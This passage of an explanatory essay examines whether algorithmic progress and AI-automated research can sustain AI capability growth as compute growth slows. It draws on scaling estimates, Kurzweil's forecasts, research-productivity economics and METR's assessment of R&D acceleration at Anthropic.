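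This requires each doubling of training compute to lengthen the horizon by about the same percentage. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use the same algorithms. A single slope fitted both families well across four orders of magnitude of compute, and it implies that each doubling lengthens the horizon by about 37 percent. The largest models fell slightly below the line, and two families are weak evidence for a general law.

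The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections, reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute growth stays near its earlier trend until about 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

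The slowdown in compute growth delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after it begins. The forecast may now overestimate these delays. By early 2026 models had moved ahead of the seven-month doubling trend it was based on, so they could pass more milestones while compute was still growing quickly.

The same rule applies to the spending limit calculated above. If a leading company's computing power now quadruples every year and later grows by only 54 percent a year, its logarithmic growth rate falls to about 31 percent of its present value. METR's recent doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 14 months. By this measure, AI would still improve exponentially, but at about a third of the current rate.

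The weakest assumption is that experimental compute alone drives better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers contribute. In that version, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50, if the number of researchers kept growing as before. But in their main model, they assume that AI systems cannot speed up research enough to make up for scarce compute.

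A forecast based only on compute also leaves out sudden changes of method. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities rose by about 6 points a year for models without reasoning and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown at a steady fivefold a year since 2020, so such a forecast would have missed the faster rise in capabilities.

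## Can better algorithms and automated research replace hardware gains?

Better algorithms have recently added about as much to AI's abilities as extra computing power has, and possibly more. They could make up for slower growth in computing power, but probably only if AI systems do much of the research. The strongest evidence that AI systems already do comes from one company, which has kept most of it secret.

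On a generous reading of the many-paradigms reply, growth moves to software once chips improve too slowly. Kurzweil defined a paradigm as a method of solving a problem, which is broad enough to allow this. But a better algorithm improves capability per dollar, or how much a model can do for a given cost, without changing the computations per dollar that his charts show.

### Measuring an algorithm

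Capability has no natural unit, so the shape of its growth depends on the scale used to measure it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring algorithms by the training compute they need to reach a fixed level of performance. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that amount. If this year's methods reach last year's level with a sixth of the compute, efficiency has risen sixfold.

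To estimate it, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its algorithms. The constant k describes how much extra compute helps. They estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, and attributed the remaining differences between models to b. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

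| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

All three families come from Meta, but their results still differ widely. The full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

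The central estimates attribute slightly over half of the gain in capability to algorithms. Better algorithms added 0.30 units of capability a year, and a fivefold yearly increase in training compute would add 0.27 (0.168 × ln 5). The total, 0.57, is close to the 0.55 units a year that leading models gained.

Together, the sixfold gain and the 49 percent yearly improvement in chips' price-performance cut the cost of reaching a fixed capability about ninefold a year, halving it roughly every four months. Kurzweil's formula requires computing power per dollar to double every ten and a half months by 2026. The faster fall in cost doesn't show that the formula holds, because his figures for the twentieth century leave out better software.

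Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That limit is about five times the estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. If training compute had grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, leading models would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by early 2026.

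"Most Claude models" includes small, cheap ones, which makes the comparison less striking. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said some of the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs had advanced the frontier (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Kaplan also says public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Ho and colleagues had to rely on public figures, so they may have underestimated the contribution of algorithms. Even so, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

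### Gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. This is often false. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as training runs get larger.

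That essay draws on work by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, the improvements they could identify together gave less than a hundredfold gain. At the scale of leading models, they could account for a gain of almost 7,000-fold, mostly from the switch to Transformers. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 50 percent a year, roughly the pace at which AI chips improve.

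If training runs stopped growing, developers would keep the Transformer's present advantage, but it would no longer increase. Other gains can happen only once. Until 2022, for example, developers made their models too large for the amount of training text, and correcting this saved a lot of compute.

Tom Davidson, who studies AI's effect on its own development, thinks scale matters less than these results suggest. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he argues that companies probably compare each new model with a recent one, so compute has little time to grow in between. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations and, a year later, a better one with 3 × 10^25. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company had used the new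 methods at the old scale, the gain might have been 2.5-fold.

On a logarithmic scale, holding compute fixed removes about a quarter of the progress in this example. The real share could be larger or smaller, because Davidson is guessing how companies do the calculation. He asks them to publish the figures needed to check it.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that software would hold back the progress Kurzweil forecast. Faster machines would not be enough without programs as capable as the brain, and writing those programs would require a scientific theory of how the brain thinks. They argued that progress in that science slows because each advance uncovers more complexity and demands more specialised knowledge, an effect they called the complexity brake.

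Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than its wiring. The human genome, which contains the instructions for building a brain, compresses to about 50 million bytes, so much of the wiring must consist of repeated patterns. He also denied that software was improving slowly. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors made solving it about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made it about 43,000 times faster again. Algorithms for other problems, though, have improved much less.

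Allen and Greaves were wrong that capable AI would require a theory of the brain, since AI companies have built very capable models without one. Their "complexity brake" is harder to dismiss, because chipmakers ran into something like it while Moore's law was still on schedule. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Transistor counts kept growing at a nearly steady 35 percent a year because companies increased this effort by about 7 percent a year.

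### When can research speed itself up?

Economists describe this with the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used, with research effort L in place of experimental computing:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

A is now the level of technology in general, and δ is a constant. As before, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Usually λ is below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The growth rate of technology rises only while

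λ × (growth rate of research effort) > β × (growth rate of technology).

If the two sides are equal, technology grows exponentially at a steady rate. This was roughly true of chips, and the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply that β was about a fifth of λ. If chipmakers had stopped increasing their research effort, growth would have kept slowing, though the equation sets no ceiling on the level of technology.

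AI could change the left side of the condition. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling their algorithmic efficiency doubles the research those chips can do, so effort grows as fast as technology. The condition then reduces to λ > β. The historical figures for chips easily satisfy it, but each new generation also needs years of work on factories. Software has a faster cycle, but its values of λ and β are much less certain.

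When growth is steady, the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. AI companies don't publish how fast their research inputs grow. If inputs grew fivefold a year, as training compute does, a sixfold annual gain in efficiency would give a ratio of about 1.1, and the fourfold estimate from LLaMA 2 would give about 0.9. The threshold is 1.

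The test is harder to pass when research depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the computing power available for experiments stays fixed, only half the inputs can grow, so the ratio must exceed 2. More efficient algorithms might lower that threshold by also reducing the computing power each experiment needs.

### Is AI already supplying the effort?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

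The public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

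Such an index can produce false alarms. When Ho and colleagues looked for a speed-up in simulated data that contained none, they found one 38 percent of the time. METR also had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't judge how much it adds.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. A new training method can have a similar effect without any automated research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in its index almost doubled in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. METR's comparison period begins around then, so the speed-up at Anthropic is in addition to the earlier one.

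Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires much more than double the research labour. Growth in training compute contributes part of the progress, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also makes new ideas harder to find sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, estimates that the labour must increase roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic staff informally report.

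Algorithms that improved this much faster could fully replace growth in training compute. At the central rates above, algorithms improve sixfold a year and compute grows fivefold, which together equal a thirtyfold yearly increase in compute with fixed algorithms. Without growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve 1.9 times as fast as before to match that. If spending limits reduced compute growth to 54 percent a year, 1.7 times as fast would be enough.

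However, some of the acceleration may depend on more computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments. In his model, experiments matter almost as much as labour, and allowing for the extra computing reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. If he is right, a shortage of computing would slow algorithmic research too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far, but Anthropic redacted that analysis.

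OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a narrower measure, the share of research tasks that AI agents finish without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, that share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

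These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and completing more of those tasks doesn't speed up research by the same amount. In a September post in the same series, OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because research has many other bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day, so a spending limit would restrict automated research too.

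### How high would the plateau be?

If λ exceeds β once AI does the research, the equation makes A infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil rejected that outcome in his own model. In a 2003 discussion with the writer Vernor Vinge and Hans Moravec, he preferred growth at a rate proportional to A × log A, which produces a double exponential that stays finite at every date. Ord considers this growth rate plausible if each AI researcher contributes slightly more as the number of researchers grows, but he warns that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily cancel the effect.

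Ord doubts infinite growth because an improvement takes time to feed back into research, a delay he calls the generation time. In 1985 the AI theorist Ray Solomonoff imagined machines doing the work behind Moore's law. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the faster machines achieve the next in one year and the one after in six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This works only if the generation time keeps shrinking towards zero. Designing a better pretraining method takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades. If there is a minimum generation time, growth stays finite however large each improvement is.

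Ord thinks growth could plausibly start as an exponential at the pace of human research, then speed up as AI takes over more of the work. It would settle into a faster exponential once the generation time stops falling, then flatten as it nears a ceiling. Kurzweil and Modis could each find support in parts of this curve. The ceiling might come from the best possible neural network, the limits of silicon chips or information missing from the training data, and any of these could stop growth far below the limits of intelligence.

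Measurements from the accelerating phase can't establish where the ceiling is, or even confirm that growth is on course to reach infinity in finite time. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the capability would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is the same t-squared form that Kurzweil mistook for a double exponential in his 2001 essay.

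For people living through such growth, how high algorithmic efficiency rises before levelling off matters more than whether it levels off. At the recent rate of sixfold a year, a total gain of tenfold would amount to about fifteen months of progress. A millionfold gain would amount to nearly eight years of progress at that rate, though AI-assisted research could achieve it in much less time.
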